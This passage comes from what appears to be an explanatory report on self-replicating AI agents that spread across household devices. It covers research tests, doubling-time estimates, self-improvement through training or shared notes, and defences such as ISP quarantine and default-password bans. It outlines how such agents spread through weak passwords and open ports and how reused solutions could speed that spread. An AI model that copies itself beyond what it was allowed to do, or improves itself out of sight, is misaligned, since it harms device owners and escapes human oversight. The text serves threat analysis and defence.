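Developers sometimes test open-weight models before release. In 2025, OpenAI trained the larger of its two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible at hacking and biology. Guan and colleagues object that this kind of evaluation relies mainly on extra training to find the worst case and neglects what a better harness can add. Only the smaller gpt-oss model, with about 20 billion parameters, counts as low-compute.

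Regular testing would require staff and a safe test environment, which Guan and colleagues found took considerable work to build. Computing costs are a smaller obstacle, since renting the 30 processors the Toronto team used would cost about $10,000 for a week. Palisade has released its test setup, and the Toronto team plans to release its simulated network, but not the worm, when the paper is formally published. Other researchers could then add protected machines and live defenders.

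### Whether the warning would come in time

In Anthropic's view, slow replicators would be an early sign of faster ones. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number, so defenders might be able to study it while there were still few copies. A faster replicator would probably exploit some of the same weak passwords and open ports, so fixing those after the first outbreak would help against the second.

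This works only if somebody recognises the slow replicator as an AI agent. XCPE ran on household TV boxes for years before its takedown, and an AI agent doing similar work might look like another botnet. The interval between the slow replicator and a faster one could also be very short. In the earlier estimates for TV boxes, reusing a solved setup cut the doubling time from 44 days to about three without changing the model. If the copies shared that solution, the slow replicator could speed up that much almost as soon as people noticed it.

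A fast replicator might have no slow predecessor. Someone could use a frontier model to write an efficient program and then release it directly, just as Slammer was released.

*The Next Ecology*, a forum post, gives another reason to doubt that watching frontier laboratories would provide advance warning. It argues that replicators might improve themselves using methods suited to the resources they control, without having to please customers or build the best model. They could then develop abilities that had never appeared in those laboratories, and other replicators might copy their methods.

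*Self-Replicating Language Models* gives some reason to think that self-improvement would be difficult at first. A model that copies its file exactly produces no variation for natural selection to act on. Teaching a new model, even one with 0.6 billion parameters, takes billions of tokens and days on a graphics processor. At the speed of Anthropic's 15 TV boxes, one copy would need about 81 years to write a billion tokens. A network of 133,000 such copies could write them in under six hours, but would still have to do the training. Self-improvement by training therefore seems much more plausible for a large network than for a new one, which makes early removal more valuable.

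Replicators can also improve without training. A spreading agent could, from the beginning, accumulate notes from earlier copies, like the notes that helped Anthropic's 9-billion-parameter model.

How much warning defenders need depends on what they plan to do. Anthropic recommends that internet providers quarantine customers with infected devices, as some did during the Mirai outbreak. A provider that has prepared for this could start within days. Getting safer devices into homes takes much longer. Britain has banned easily guessable default passwords on new connected products, but people keep using their old products. If households replace TV boxes every five years at a steady rate, a rule for new boxes covers half of those in use after two and a half years.

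On October 12, 2026, Anthropic published a forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on the simplified tests within three months. An internet provider could write a quarantine plan in that time, but almost every vulnerable device will still be in use. A laboratory success would probably give more warning than an outbreak. If the first sign were an incident with harm above the legal threshold, the people in it would get no warning.
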